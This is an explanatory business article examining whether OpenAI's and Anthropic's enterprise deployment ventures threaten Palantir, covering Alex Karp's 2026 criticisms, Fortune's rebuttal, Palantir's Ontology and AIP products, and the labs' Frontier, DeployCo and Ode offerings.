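# Why OpenAI and Anthropic threaten Palantir's business: Fortune's July 2026 argument and the evidence

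## What did Alex Karp say about the AI labs, and what did Fortune answer?

Palantir Technologies is an American software company that combines an organisation's scattered data and builds tools for analysing and acting on it. Alex Karp, its chief executive, founded it in 2003 with the investor Peter Thiel and others. It became known for its defence and intelligence work, but companies are now just as important to its business. In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir's revenue was $2.3 billion, and its sales to American companies overtook its sales to the American government for the first time, according to Gerut (2026) in *Palantir's revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion*.

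OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Both are frontier labs, meaning companies that train the most capable AI models. Palantir instead connects other companies' models to its customers' data, so the labs are both its suppliers and its rivals. Fortune (2026) wrote in March 2026 that the US Department of Defense had been using Claude mainly through Palantir.

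In July 2026, Karp accused the AI labs on television of charging companies for little of value while taking their know-how. Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn, replied six days later in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp is wrong about the threat Anthropic and OpenAI* (Kahn, 2026), arguing that most companies have no reason to fear this, but that Palantir might.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, small units that are often a word or part of one, and the labs usually charge business customers by the token. A customer's software normally reaches the model through an API (application programming interface). The software sends a request and receives an answer, while the model stays on machines that the lab or a cloud provider runs. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so anyone can download the model, modify it and run it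 on their own machines. A company that does this pays for computing power instead of tokens and can keep its data in-house.

### The interview of July 1

Karp appeared on CNBC's *Squawk Box* to discuss a new deal with the chip maker Nvidia, under which Palantir will supply Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron models to government agencies and critical industries. He spent much of the next 20 minutes talking about the AI labs.

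Karp's first complaint was that customers get nothing for their money. Speaking as a typical American company, he said, "I'm going to get no value, and they're going to get my IP." This was his most widely repeated line, and PC Gamer's *'Something has gone completely wrong'* has the fullest version. In *Alex Karp is saying what every angry CEO is thinking about AI*, Wall Street Journal columnist Tim Higgins (2026) reports Karp's claim that people at every company he deals with are "livid" and tell him, "I am paying for tokens that create no value." Karp also said that the labs had oversold their models.

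Karp then questioned how the labs charge. He argued that someone who could make you a billion dollars tomorrow would ask for a share of it, say 30%. "Why are they charging for tokens if it's so valuable?" he asked. The implication is that sellers who bill by the unit don't believe their own claims about its value.

The accusation about know-how is the most serious of the three and the hardest to pin down. Karp calls this know-how alpha, a finance term for a return above the market's, which he uses for whatever gives a business its edge. He said the labs "are stealing" their customers' weights and alpha, in the wording of Tom's Hardware's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp claims AI companies are stealing customers' data* (2026). The supposed mechanism is that models improve when they get new information, and customers provide it every time they use one. The lab would then be paid for the use and also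 keep the information, which could later help someone else copy the customer's business.

The Stack describes another fear among customers, that the labs will use what they have seen to build their own applications.

Karp also made a much weaker version of the charge in the same interview. He said that companies want to know who owns the data, where it is stored and whether their prompts are secure, and that trust will return only when they can get answers. A company can reasonably ask these questions without believing that anyone has stolen anything. Kahn's reply deals mostly with the stronger charge.

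Karp also applied the argument to defence, asking whether the country would "outsource the battlefield of this country to the consensus view in Silicon Valley". He argued that military and commercial customers alike should control their own computing, models, data and alpha.

Karp relied on private conversations for evidence. He named no dissatisfied company, and told the presenters to ring a chief executive and check. Quartz (2026) does note that Uber and Microsoft had capped or restricted their employees' access to expensive AI coding tools after budgets overran. That supports a complaint about price, but it doesn't establish that the tokens were worthless, and it has no bearing on theft. Karp also had something to sell, and Higgins reports that he acknowledged this. The Stack found the interview "fairly sober" and "extremely self-serving", which seems about right.

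Accounts differ on whether Karp named his targets. His reported remarks about Anthropic are friendly. Axios' *The revolt against U.S. AI labs* (2026) has him calling its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a "historic figure" and marvelling at the company's growth, and Quartz has him joking that he enjoys their private debates. In the accusations that reporters quote, he says only "they" and "them", as in "I'm not throwing shade at them" in TechRadar's *'Something has gone completely wrong'*, and the reporters supply the names OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardly anyone doubted whom he meant, but these reports don't support quoting Karp as saying that OpenAI or Anthropic steals.

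Karp's phrase "wealth tax" doesn't fit well as a name for the labs' high fees, though TechRadar and Farrell (2026), in *Palantir CEO Alex Karp doesn't hold back in interview*, both read it that way. Farrell quotes him as saying that it "starts with the billionaires" and that everyone at the table "is going to be paying a wealth tax", but the people at the table were television presenters, not buyers of tokens. Karp may have meant costs that companies pass on to the public, or possibly a literal tax. Farrell also reports that Karp accused Silicon Valley's "nerds" of being on drugs, but in PC Gamer's longer quotation Karp is referring to himself. He says that executives who won't speak in public leave it to a "crazy person that apparently is on drugs", and adds that drugs are the one thing he doesn't do.

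### From June to November

The interview was one of a series of attacks.

- Early June: at AIPCon, Palantir's customer conference, Karp mocked "tokenmaxxing", the habit of using as many tokens as possible and treating the total as a sign of progress. He compared it to pornography addiction, as Billionaires.Africa's *Palantir's billionaire founder says companies are using AI all day* (2026) reported.
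- June 10: on CNBC, Karp said that AI companies do not know how unlikeable they are, and called OpenAI's new deployment company, a venture for putting its models to work inside businesses, a "complete farce". The account comes from Business Insider's *Palantir CEO says AI companies 'don't understand how unlikeable they are'* (2026).
- June 30: Palantir posted a nine-point manifesto on "AI sovereignty" on X. According to Zhao (2026), in *狂喷大模型巨头！Palantir CEO：他们商业模式有巨大问题*, it warned that whoever controls an institution's model weights controls its fate, and that token sellers have a reason for refusing to charge by value.
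- July 1: the *Squawk Box* interview.
- The following week: Palantir published a white paper, *Institutional Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, with 15 steps that companies and governments could take to protect themselves from the labs.
- November 2: presenting Palantir's third-quarter results, Karp said that sovereign AI, Palantir's term for AI whose data, models and computing the customer controls, was creating "the most dramatic dichotomy between haves and have nots" of his 30 years in business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO Karp* (2026) carries the remark.

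In early June Karp was laughing at customers who burned tokens all day, but by July he was describing them as victims and blaming the companies that sold them the tokens. By November Palantir had turned the complaint into a sales pitch. On the results call, Ryan Taylor, Palantir's chief revenue officer, told analysts that the defence contractor L3Harris had tuned open models on its own data and, in under 48 hours, beaten the frontier model it had been using, according to the transcript in 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

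David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser and a longtime critic of Anthropic, endorsed Karp's interview. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar case more calmly in a June essay, arguing that a company should be able to replace its general-purpose model without losing the expertise it has built up around it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had replied directly when Higgins wrote on July 11. One unnamed insider at a lab told Higgins that they "would be fools reacting to Karpian theatrics".

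### Kahn's reply

Kahn's column appeared on July 7 in *Eye on AI*, a Fortune newsletter. According to its headline, Karp is wrong about the threat that the two labs "pose to most enterprises". The word "most" matters because a second sentence reads, "That doesn't mean he doesn't have something to lose." Kahn allows that Karp has a point, "but only if you squint", and finds much of the rest of what he said self-serving, inaccurate or contradictory.

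Kahn concedes that many large companies worry that AI isn't paying for itself. They also worry about the cost of tokens, especially when they use the most advanced models as agents, which work through a task in many steps. But he says some companies report real value, particularly in software development and customer service. When companies don't see value, Kahn often attributes this to their picking the wrong uses or not reorganising work around the technology. He adds that worried companies can't be "chillaxing", as Karp had said they were, but this is a weak objection because Karp was plainly being sarcastic and called the same companies livid.

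Kahn sees nothing odd in charging by the token. An electricity company bills for each unit, whatever the customer does with it, and Microsoft doesn't ask for a share of a deal that a PowerPoint presentation helped to win. On this view, value-based pricing, in which the seller charges according to the customer's gain, is a poor fit for a general-purpose technology. Palantir prices that way, so Kahn calls Karp's argument self-serving. His better objection is that a lab that carried out whole tasks for a share of the proceeds would learn more about a customer's business than one that sold tokens, so Karp's solution to the pricing problem would make the know-how problem worse. The same worry applies to Palantir, though Kahn doesn't say so.

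On Karp's claim of theft, Kahn writes that there is "no evidence that this is literally true", at least in the way Karp seemed to suggest, although a subheading reads "Little evidence". Kahn relies on the vendors' stated policies. The leading labs say they have no direct access to business customers' prompts, outputs or data, and don't train on them unless the customer opts in. OpenAI and Anthropic do study anonymised usage for economic research, but only from their consumer services and their own APIs. That excludes most large companies, which reach the models through Microsoft's, Amazon's or Google's cloud. A lab is also not about to start making jumbo jets in competition with Boeing.

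Kahn makes an exception for "design partners", companies that test a lab's unreleased models and let the lab see much more of how they work. He thinks a lab may have exploited this access at least once, with the design-software company Figma, whose chief executive complained that Anthropic had not been candid about a competing product. Kahn is suspicious of similar stories about other companies because they come from people with "axes to grind", many of them Palantir investors. He considers it far-fetched that Anthropic intends to enter all of its customers' industries.

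The last claim, which Kahn attributes to a friend in finance, is that Karp is really bothered by the prospect of OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. Both were likely to do so, and big investors might sell other technology stocks, including Palantir's, to buy the new shares. Kahn closes with the proverb "just because you're paranoid, doesn't mean they aren't out to get you", a joke at Karp's expense that also half concedes his point.

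Kahn's column contains oddly little about Palantir itself. Under a subheading saying that a few companies have reason to worry and that "Palantir is one of them", he discusses Palantir only as a stock that the labs' accusers had bought and fund managers might sell. He doesn't say that Palantir is a design partner of either lab, or which of its products a lab could replace. He also doesn't mention any rivalry over government work or answer Karp's remark about the battlefield. Five days earlier, Axios had reported more directly that Palantir "increasingly competes with OpenAI and Anthropic" to be the platform through which companies and governments use AI.

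## What does Palantir sell, and what does it need from the labs?

Palantir's four main products are Gotham, Foundry, Apollo and AIP. Whether a lab could replace them depends on what each one does. Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025 to the American securities regulator, is a good guide to how they fit together.

Gotham is Palantir's defence and intelligence product. It combines data from sensors and other sources in near real time, so that analysts and commanders can work from the same information. It also helps analysts pass their findings to the people who plan and carry out missions. Foundry does a similar job for organisations of any kind. It combines data from their separate systems and gives staff tools to clean it, analyse it and build applications with it. All of Palantir's commercial customers use Foundry, as do many of its government customers.

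Apollo, which is less well known, installs and updates Palantir's software wherever the customer runs it, whether in a public cloud, on the customer's own servers or on equipment in the field. This matters to armies and factories that can't or won't depend on somebody else's cloud. Customers can also use Apollo to distribute their own software.

AIP, short for Artificial Intelligence Platform, is the newest of the four, and Palantir began deploying it in 2023. It connects language models to the data and processes a customer already has in Foundry or Gotham, and includes tools for building and testing AI agents. Palantir doesn't develop its own large language models, as The Information noted in August 2026, so its suppliers bear the cost of training them. Palantir's capital spending in the first half of that year was only $22 million.

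### The Ontology, step by step

These products centre on the Ontology, Palantir's shared model of a customer's business. In its documentation, Palantir likens it to a "digital twin" of the organisation. Suppose an airline keeps its flight schedule, maintenance records and crew rosters in three separate databases, each with its own code for the same aircraft.

The work starts with objects. An object type defines a kind of thing or event, and the objects are the individual cases. knuckles-team's *Object & Link Types*, a third party's copy of Palantir's documentation, uses the example of an "airport" object type. JFK and Heathrow are objects of that type, and an airport's name and country are two of its properties. Engineers map the airline's existing tables onto such types. A row in the maintenance database and a row in the schedule can then feed the same aircraft object, so staff no longer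 have to deal with the three codes.

The engineers then define link types, which Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* describes as relationships between objects. A flight, for example, is linked to its aircraft, its crew and two airports. When an aircraft breaks down, a user can follow the links to find which flights will be affected, instead of asking a programmer to combine three databases.

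A good data warehouse can do much of that. Palantir emphasizes the next step more, in which the airline defines what people may do with the objects. Palantir's *The Ontology system* calls objects "nouns" and actions "verbs". An action type is a set of changes that a user can make all at once. For "Swap aircraft", for example, a user might choose a flight and a replacement aircraft. The software would then check that the replacement is airworthy and in the right city, and change the affected records in a single transaction. According to knuckles-team's *Action Types Overview*, which also copies Palantir's documentation, a customer can build an action from simple rules or write a program for it. The software can also send the changes back to the airline's operational systems, so the maintenance staff and the roster office see the swap in the programs they already use.

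The restrictions that the airline sets on its source data also apply to whatever its staff build from that data, and it can limit access by role, purpose or time. Palantir's platforms log sensitive actions and record where each piece of data came from and how it has changed. An auditor should therefore be able to find out who swapped the aircraft and what information that person had.

The individual ideas are ordinary, but applying them to a real company is hard. Someone has to discover that three codes mean the same aircraft and learn which conditions the airline really applies to a swap. Palantir tells investors that putting its platforms in place can be "a complex and lengthy process". The result is specific to the customer, who would have to rebuild much of it to move to another supplier.

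### How AIP calls a language model

Suppose a controller at the airline asks an AIP agent to find a replacement for a grounded aircraft. AIP gives the language model the relevant data as objects it can read, and the airline's permitted actions as tools it can call. The model might then propose "swap aircraft", with the flight and the replacement filled in. The model has no direct access to the databases here. Palantir's software carries out the action, subject to the airline's conditions.

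Whether a person must approve the swap depends on how the airline has set up AIP. Palantir describes "integrated human review checkpoints" within AIP's workflows, and says that software alone should not make decisions that affect people's rights and freedoms. But Palantir's *AIP capabilities* also describes automations that run across a company's processes, so the customer presumably chooses how many checkpoints to include. An airline might let an agent reorder spare parts unsupervised but require a person's approval before it changes the flight schedule.

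Requests to a model pass through Palantir on their way to the lab. Palantir's *LLM-provider compatible APIs* describes how a developer writes a request in Anthropic's or OpenAI's usual format but sends it to the customer's own Foundry address, with a Foundry access token. The developer specifies the model in one field of the request. The customer's administrators decide which families of models are available, and can set this separately for organisations that share an installation. In an example in Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, only one organisation can use the Claude models that Amazon's cloud supplies.

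That single field makes it easy to replace one Claude model with a newer one. Switching from Claude to GPT this way takes more work because the two labs' request formats differ. Palantir's application-building tools hide more of the difference because they draw on a common catalogue of models. Palantir's *Model Catalog* sorts these models by lifecycle stage, from experimental to stable to "sunset". Palantir warns users before retiring a model and recommends a replacement.

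A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, and a long conversation can be hard to move between models. Palantir warns developers, for example, that from GPT-6.2 onwards OpenAI may discard a model's earlier reasoning if they change what came before it. AIP's evaluation suites help customers by letting them run the same tests on the old and new models before switching. Palantir told analysts in November that L3Harris had switched from a frontier model to a tuned open one, which suggests that a determined customer can switch quickly.

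As of November 19, 2026, the supported models listed in Palantir's documentation included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia, as well as Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi and DeepSeek. Many are available from more than one provider. For example, customers can get Claude Opus 5.5 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud. Palantir also hosts a few open-weight models itself, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS, and customers can connect their own models or accounts. Fewer models are available to customers who must keep their requests within one region or who work in the more secure American government environments.

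Palantir's customers sometimes have to wait for the newest models. In July 2026, users of Palantir's community forum were asking when GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 would reach AIP. By November 19, Palantir's list included GPT-5.6, Grok 4.5 and several of their successors, but no Claude Fable model. A customer with its own Anthropic account might be able to connect one. Still, a company that wants Anthropic's strongest public models as soon as they appear can get them more simply from Anthropic directly.

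### From a free trial to a large contract

Palantir goes after large, difficult projects, often at organisations that have already spent heavily on software that never worked. It reasons that the high installation costs and the risk of failure keep smaller competitors away. Those costs and risks also make buyers nervous, so Palantir lets them try its products first, free or at low cost. These pilots used to take months. Palantir now also runs AIP bootcamps, in which it sets up working applications on the customer's own data within days.

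Forward-deployed engineers are central to this method. They work inside the customer's organisation, where they learn how it operates, connect its data and build the first applications. The labs have since adopted the idea. Palantir says that this work also shows it which products and features to develop, and helps it bring new uses to "existing and potential customers". It also says that it isn't in the business of collecting, mining or selling data. Learning what kind of software an airline needs is very different from taking the airline's records. But a company that worries about what a lab might learn from its prompts could reasonably ask what Palantir's engineers learn in its offices.

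Palantir often takes six to nine months to get from a first demonstration to a sale, and a year or more with some customers. Some recent deals have closed faster: Ryan Taylor said that some customers were signing first deals of $80 million to $96 million within months, Fortune (2026) reported in February. Dolphin Research attributes the $96 million deal to a healthcare company that had completed a bootcamp. Palantir generally offers terms of one to five years, so that deal could be worth as little as about $19 million a year.

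Other customers start small and expand. MarketBeat reports two of Taylor's examples. During 2025, the annual value of a utility's contract rose from $7 million to $31 million, and that of an energy company's contract rose from $4 million to more than $20 million.

Taylor chose these cases to impress investors, and most customers pay far less. Palantir had 954 customers at the end of 2025. The top 20 brought in an average of $93.9 million each that year, or about two-fifths of its revenue in total, while the others averaged less than $3 million. A lab could therefore do Palantir serious damage by winning over a few of its largest customers.

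Palantir's contracts give it limited protection against losing customers. Many let customers leave early without giving a reason, and customers have no obligation to renew. Palantir put the remaining value of its contracts at $11.2 billion at the end of 2025, but warned that it has historically not collected the full value of its deals. Having to rebuild the Ontology elsewhere probably does more than the legal terms to keep customers from leaving. Palantir's three largest customers of 2025 had been with it for ten years on average.

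### Does Palantir charge by the value it creates?

What Palantir has disclosed supports Kahn's remark that it prices by value only in a loose sense.

Palantir says it sells products rather than labour. Many large organisations are used to paying for programmers' time and owning the resulting code. Palantir instead provides, operates and maintains its standard platforms for a fixed term, and generally spreads the revenue over that term. When discussing how to attract a broader range of customers, it mentions "subscription-based or usage-based pricing structures", and says its pricing models have changed before and may change again.

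Those are ordinary ways of selling software, and neither gives Palantir a share of the customer's gains. Charging for usage is similar to charging for tokens. Cloud Wars quotes Karp as saying of Palantir that "we are downstream from the value creation". That suggests Palantir does well when its customers do, but it doesn't show how a contract would measure the benefit.

The sales method does create some connection between price and value. A customer who starts with a cheap pilot can see results before committing tens of millions of dollars, and will presumably spend more if the software is useful. Both sides must also have some idea of what the software is worth to the buyer when they negotiate a contract of that size. If this is what Kahn meant by value-based pricing, he is right. But this connection is much weaker than the 30% share in Karp's example, and Karp's taunt about the labs could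 also be directed at Palantir, by asking why it sells subscriptions to its software if the software is so valuable.

Palantir has occasionally bought shares in companies, some of them young, as they signed contracts for its software, and it has also accepted securities as payment. Some of the young companies went bankrupt or ended their contracts. These arrangements contributed only $15.3 million of Palantir's revenue in 2025, too little to show how it charges most customers.

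### Supplier and rival

A lab can earn money from a Palantir customer in two ways. The customer can use the lab's model through AIP, and then the lab supplies one component while Palantir controls the software around it. Or the customer can buy the model directly from the lab, along with any tools and engineers the lab provides to connect it to the company's data, in which case Palantir may earn nothing. Many customers will do both.

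Karp defends the first arrangement by arguing that a model is not enough by itself. Constellation Research's *Palantir delivers strong Q4, sees 2026 US commercial revenue surge ahead* quotes his letter to shareholders: "The large language models alone will not lead us to salvation." On this view, the airline needs the links, the permitted actions and the audit trail, and the model is the easiest part to replace. This is a plausible account of how AIP works today, but it doesn't rule out the labs building the other parts too.

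Palantir says it is "fundamentally competing with the internal software development efforts" of potential customers. It also lists as competitors large software companies, government contractors, systems integrators (firms that combine other companies' technology into a working system) and newer entrants. OpenAI and Anthropic would fit among the newer entrants, but competition from internal development may matter more. If AI coding tools make it much cheaper for companies to build their own data platforms, the labs could take business from Palantir without offering a competing platform.

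Palantir also warns investors that a larger competitor could bundle products, sell at a loss or keep its technology closed to others. Palantir's platforms have to work with other companies' products, and it says that if one of those companies developed competing software, "that provider may choose not to support one or more of our platforms". Palantir wrote this about third-party technology in general, but it also applies to frontier labs. A lab could reserve its best model for its own applications or offer Palantir worse terms.

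Palantir could also lose a supplier for reasons other than rivalry. In March 2026 The Information reported that a Pentagon decision had put Palantir's partnership with Anthropic at risk. Having many suppliers helps in a case like that, because Palantir can move customers to another model. It would help much less if all the leading labs started selling complete systems to the same customers, although Palantir could still use open-weight models.

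## What do OpenAI and Anthropic now sell to companies beyond access to a model?

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made a separate business of deploying their models inside companies. OpenAI launched a platform for building and managing AI agents, then created a company whose engineers work on customers' premises. Anthropic set up a similar services firm with private equity investors. Both labs also sell products for particular kinds of work, such as programming and healthcare.

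Much like Karp, the labs start from the view that a language model isn't enough by itself. OpenAI (2026) wrote in *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* that what slows companies down "isn't model intelligence, it's how agents are built and run". OpenAI concludes that companies need more from OpenAI, rather than Palantir as Karp argues.

### OpenAI's agent platform

OpenAI launched its Frontier platform on February 5, 2026. A customer first connects its data warehouses, customer records, ticketing tools and internal applications. OpenAI says Frontier then becomes "a semantic layer for the enterprise", meaning a shared description of what the company's data means and how its work gets done. Every AI agent can consult it, so staff don't have to explain the business to each new one.

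The agents can then work with files, run code and use other software. They keep memories of earlier tasks, and evaluation tools show managers which agents are doing well. Each agent has its own identity and permissions, much as an employee's login opens only some systems. Agents can run on the customer's machines, in its cloud or on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says customers can keep their data where it is and use agents from other vendors.

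Frontier is the part of the labs' business that most resembles Palantir's. Fortune (2026) described it as an apparent bid to become the "operating system of the enterprise". Like Palantir's Ontology, it sits on top of a company's existing systems and is meant to give a coherent view of them as a whole.

OpenAI's launch announcement describes permissions for agents but nothing like the Ontology's action types, which have built-in conditions. An airline using Frontier to swap one aircraft for another would presumably have to rely on the agent's judgement and any checks in the airline's existing scheduling software. That may be good enough for many office tasks, but it's a weaker guarantee than a rule that always blocks an unairworthy plane.

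OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first companies to adopt Frontier. BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile had already piloted its approach. These are the kind of large organisations Palantir targets, although OpenAI at first offered the platform to only a limited set of customers.

OpenAI gives the example of an unnamed hardware maker whose engineers spent nearly half their time finding out why tests had failed. OpenAI helped the company build agents that gather simulation logs, internal documents and code, then investigate the likely cause. OpenAI says this cut the time per failure from about four hours to a few minutes. A company could hire Palantir for much the same work, since the hard part is bringing scattered records together.

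In July, OpenAI introduced Presence, another service meant to better integrate AI agents into companies, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI's latest service wants to get your company build and get better*.

### The OpenAI Deployment Company

Companies that buy software like Frontier still need someone to install it and work out what to use it for. On May 11, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a company to do this, the OpenAI Deployment Company, or DeployCo. OpenAI owns a majority of DeployCo and controls it. The private equity firm TPG leads a group of 19 partners, which also includes Bain Capital, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and SoftBank Corp. The consulting firms McKinsey, Bain & Company and Capgemini are investors too. DeployCo started with more than $4 billion to spend on operations and acquisitions.

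An engagement typically starts with a study of where AI could create the most value. The customer's managers and DeployCo's engineers then choose a few workflows to start with. The engineers design, build and test the systems on site, connecting OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. Apart from the choice of models, this closely resembles Palantir's method.

The first firm OpenAI agreed to buy for DeployCo was Tomoro, a British AI consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Tomoro had worked for the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July, DeployCo agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, for an undisclosed price. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026) noted that Northslope's founders came from Palantir.

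OpenAI has copied Palantir's approach and brought in some of the people who learned it there. According to Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, Palantir did more than any other company to shape the job of forward-deployed engineer. Until 2016, Palantir had more forward-deployed engineers than ordinary software engineers.

OpenAI also keeps an in-house team of forward-deployed engineers, separate from DeployCo. The team grew from two people in 2025 to about 140 by August 2026, when DeployCo had about 200. These figures come from *Inside OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineer Role* (Ojstersek, 2026), an article based on a conversation with Colin Jarvis, who runs the in-house team. Jarvis wants to keep his team fairly small so it can concentrate on bringing lessons back to OpenAI's researchers and product developers, while DeployCo grows to meet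 demand.

Jarvis's engineers spend about half their time on site, rising to about 80% in Japan and the United Arab Emirates. On one Japanese project, they are using AI to move a customer's old software to newer technology. An engineer might spend a day with the payments team learning what the new system mustn't break, then the next day writing tests for it. When a model kept making simple mistakes on this project, the engineers told OpenAI's researchers what kind of task it was failing at so the researchers could improve it. Palantir's engineers also bring lessons back to head office, but they can't get a supplier's model retrained as directly.

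Jarvis says a good engineer should solve the problem and then no longer be needed. If customers can manage alone afterwards, OpenAI's engineers could be much cheaper than a long Palantir subscription, although customers would still pay for the models. Palantir would answer that somebody has to keep the software running, which its subscription includes.

DeployCo started more slowly than its funding might suggest. According to Zhao's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, it was still choosing its first clients after the Northslope deal and planned to favour companies that had long worked with OpenAI. OpenAI was also putting $150 million into a network of partners, including Boston Consulting Group and Accenture, to help it sell and install its products. In August it made a deal with IBM, whose consulting business will include forward-deployed engineers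 trained by OpenAI, as Greiner (2026) reported in *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*.

### Anthropic's engineers and Ode

Anthropic announced its own services venture on May 4, a week before OpenAI's. Its founding partners were the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, which also backs OpenAI's venture. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) describes the intended customers as mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems, that lack the staff to do the work themselves.

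Anthropic gives the example of a group of medical practices. Engineers from the new firm and from Anthropic's Applied AI team would meet with clinicians and IT staff to learn what takes up their time, then build tools for tasks like medical coding and requesting insurers' approval. The tools would fit into the software that staff already use.

In May the venture bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco company that had already worked for businesses in Blackstone's portfolio. On July 15 the partners named the venture Ode with Anthropic (Hellman & Friedman, 2026). Fractional AI co-founders Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel are Ode's chief executive and chief technology officer.

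Ode had about 160 engineers by late August and was part of a $1.5 billion joint venture, to which each of the three lead partners had committed about $300 million. *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise* (Parekh, 2026) takes these figures from the Wall Street Journal and describes some of Ode's first projects. At Chamberlain Group, a Blackstone-owned maker of garage-door openers, teams of three engineers are helping to develop a home-security service that recognises familiar faces and reports deliveries. Chamberlain expects the business to bring in $500 million a year by 2030, but before the venture it had projected no more than $160 million. At the accounting firms Citrin Cooperman and Baker Tilly, Ode's engineers are studying how auditors work so that agents can take on some of the tasks.

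Chamberlain's figure is a forecast from a company whose owner also owns part of Ode, so it is weak evidence that Ode's work is good. The labs hope to grow partly through such owners, because private equity firms have influence over the companies they own and can introduce a lab's engineers to dozens of them at once. OpenAI says DeployCo's investment and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses. Palantir's salespeople, by contrast, often spend most of a year winning a single customer.

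Anthropic relies mainly on consulting firms, including Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, to serve the largest companies. PwC has promised to train 30,000 staff to use Claude, and KPMG is making it available to its 276,000 employees, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). KPMG is also Anthropic's preferred partner for private equity.

Consulting firms have reason to be uneasy about the arrangement because they are the labs' sales partners in some deals and their rivals in others, a position rather like Palantir's. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that Anthropic's joint venture would compete directly with the world's largest consultancies.

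### Products for particular fields

Some of what the labs sell needs much less installation. Anthropic sells Claude Code, an agent for programmers, and Cowork, an agent for general office work. It has released ten plugins that adapt both for banks, insurers and other financial companies, along with new data connectors and integrations with Microsoft's office software. It also has a version of Claude for creative work.

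OpenAI has a version of ChatGPT for healthcare. In November it added agents that can operate a hospital's existing programs through the screen, much as a person would, according to OpenAI's *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*. In law, customer service and several other fields, OpenAI instead works with start-ups such as Harvey and Sierra, which build agents that draw on the business information in Frontier.

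Most of these products threaten specialist software companies more than Palantir. A bank whose analysts use Claude to prepare reports can still use Foundry to combine its trading and customer records. Claude Code may be an exception, because it helps companies' own programmers compete with Palantir. OpenAI's healthcare agents may be another, since software that can operate existing programs through the screen may need less integration.

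### How much do the offers overlap?

The table compares the labs with Palantir layer by layer as of late 2026. "Direct" means a customer could reasonably choose a lab instead of Palantir for that layer.

| Layer | Palantir | OpenAI and Anthropic | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Offers other companies' models through AIP, including open-weight ones | Train and sell their own models | Partial |
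| Data connection | Foundry and Gotham combine data from separate systems | Frontier connects to databases and business applications; Anthropic offers connectors and custom work | Direct |
| Model of the business | The Ontology covers objects, their relations and permitted actions | Frontier has a "semantic layer"; Ode builds around each customer's existing workflows | Partial for OpenAI, absent from Ode's offer |
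| Permissions and audit | Restrictions follow the data, and logs record sensitive actions and where data came from | Frontier gives each agent an identity and permissions | Partial |
| Applications | Tools for each customer's operations, and for defence and intelligence | Products for programming, office work, finance and healthcare, plus custom tools | Partial |
| Engineers on site | Forward-deployed engineers | The labs' own engineers, DeployCo, Ode and consulting partners | Direct |

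The labs' services overlap most with Palantir's where the work depends on people. Any company with enough money can hire engineers and send them to a customer, and OpenAI has shown it can acquire them quickly. There is least overlap in the work that Palantir has spent years turning into standard software, such as tracing each piece of data back to its source. The labs' announcements also don't describe anything like Apollo, Palantir's tool for installing and updating software.

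Palantir is weakest in the first row of the table. When its access to Claude came into doubt in March, Gioino (2026) wrote in Fortune that Palantir risked losing "the technological inputs that make its core product work". Palantir has several suppliers, so it doesn't depend much on any one lab. But it still needs another company's model, while the labs can build everything else in the table without Palantir's permission.

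Palantir's wide choice of models is also a selling point. Ode exists to deploy Claude, and DeployCo's engineers connect customers to OpenAI's models. Fractional AI agreed to end an 11-month partnership with OpenAI when it joined Anthropic's venture, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026). Each lab's engineers will probably recommend that lab's models, even when another would be cheaper or better. Palantir has less reason to care which model its customers use, although it now has a deal to promote Nvidia's models.

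The two labs also aim at somewhat different customers. OpenAI's early Frontier users are the more immediate worry for Palantir, because it depends heavily on a few large customers. Ode's mid-sized clients probably don't pay Palantir tens of millions of dollars a year. They matter more to its future growth, since Palantir also wants to reach a broader range of companies.

### Karp's "complete farce"

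A month after DeployCo launched, Karp called it a "complete farce" on CNBC and described it as an attempt to "replicate Palantir", Business Insider reported. He said most of the people behind the AI companies' deployment efforts were "chillaxing over their latte" and reading reports about technology they didn't understand. He said they believed they "don't have to solve your problem today" because better models would solve it tomorrow.

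Alongside the insults, Karp argued that the labs choose "the simplest, easiest problems that sell tokens", according to the Miami Herald's *Palantir CEO takes pointed shot at Anthropic*. A model that is usually right may be fine for drafting an email, but a carmaker needs the correct part and an army needs its missile to hit the right target. He said that investors kept asking whether companies like Anthropic could replicate Palantir, but that "no one in enterprise factually is worried about" it.

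OpenAI didn't respond to Business Insider's request for comment. The strongest evidence in its favour so far may be the work its in-house engineers did for BBVA, a Spanish bank. The bank's staff had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk that was less than 60% accurate. Zhao reports that accuracy rose to 80% after an OpenAI engineer showed them a different way to build it, with a group of agents checking the other agents' output. "They told us: this is the way to build this kind of solution," said Fran Martínez López, who leads the transformation of the bank's risk department.

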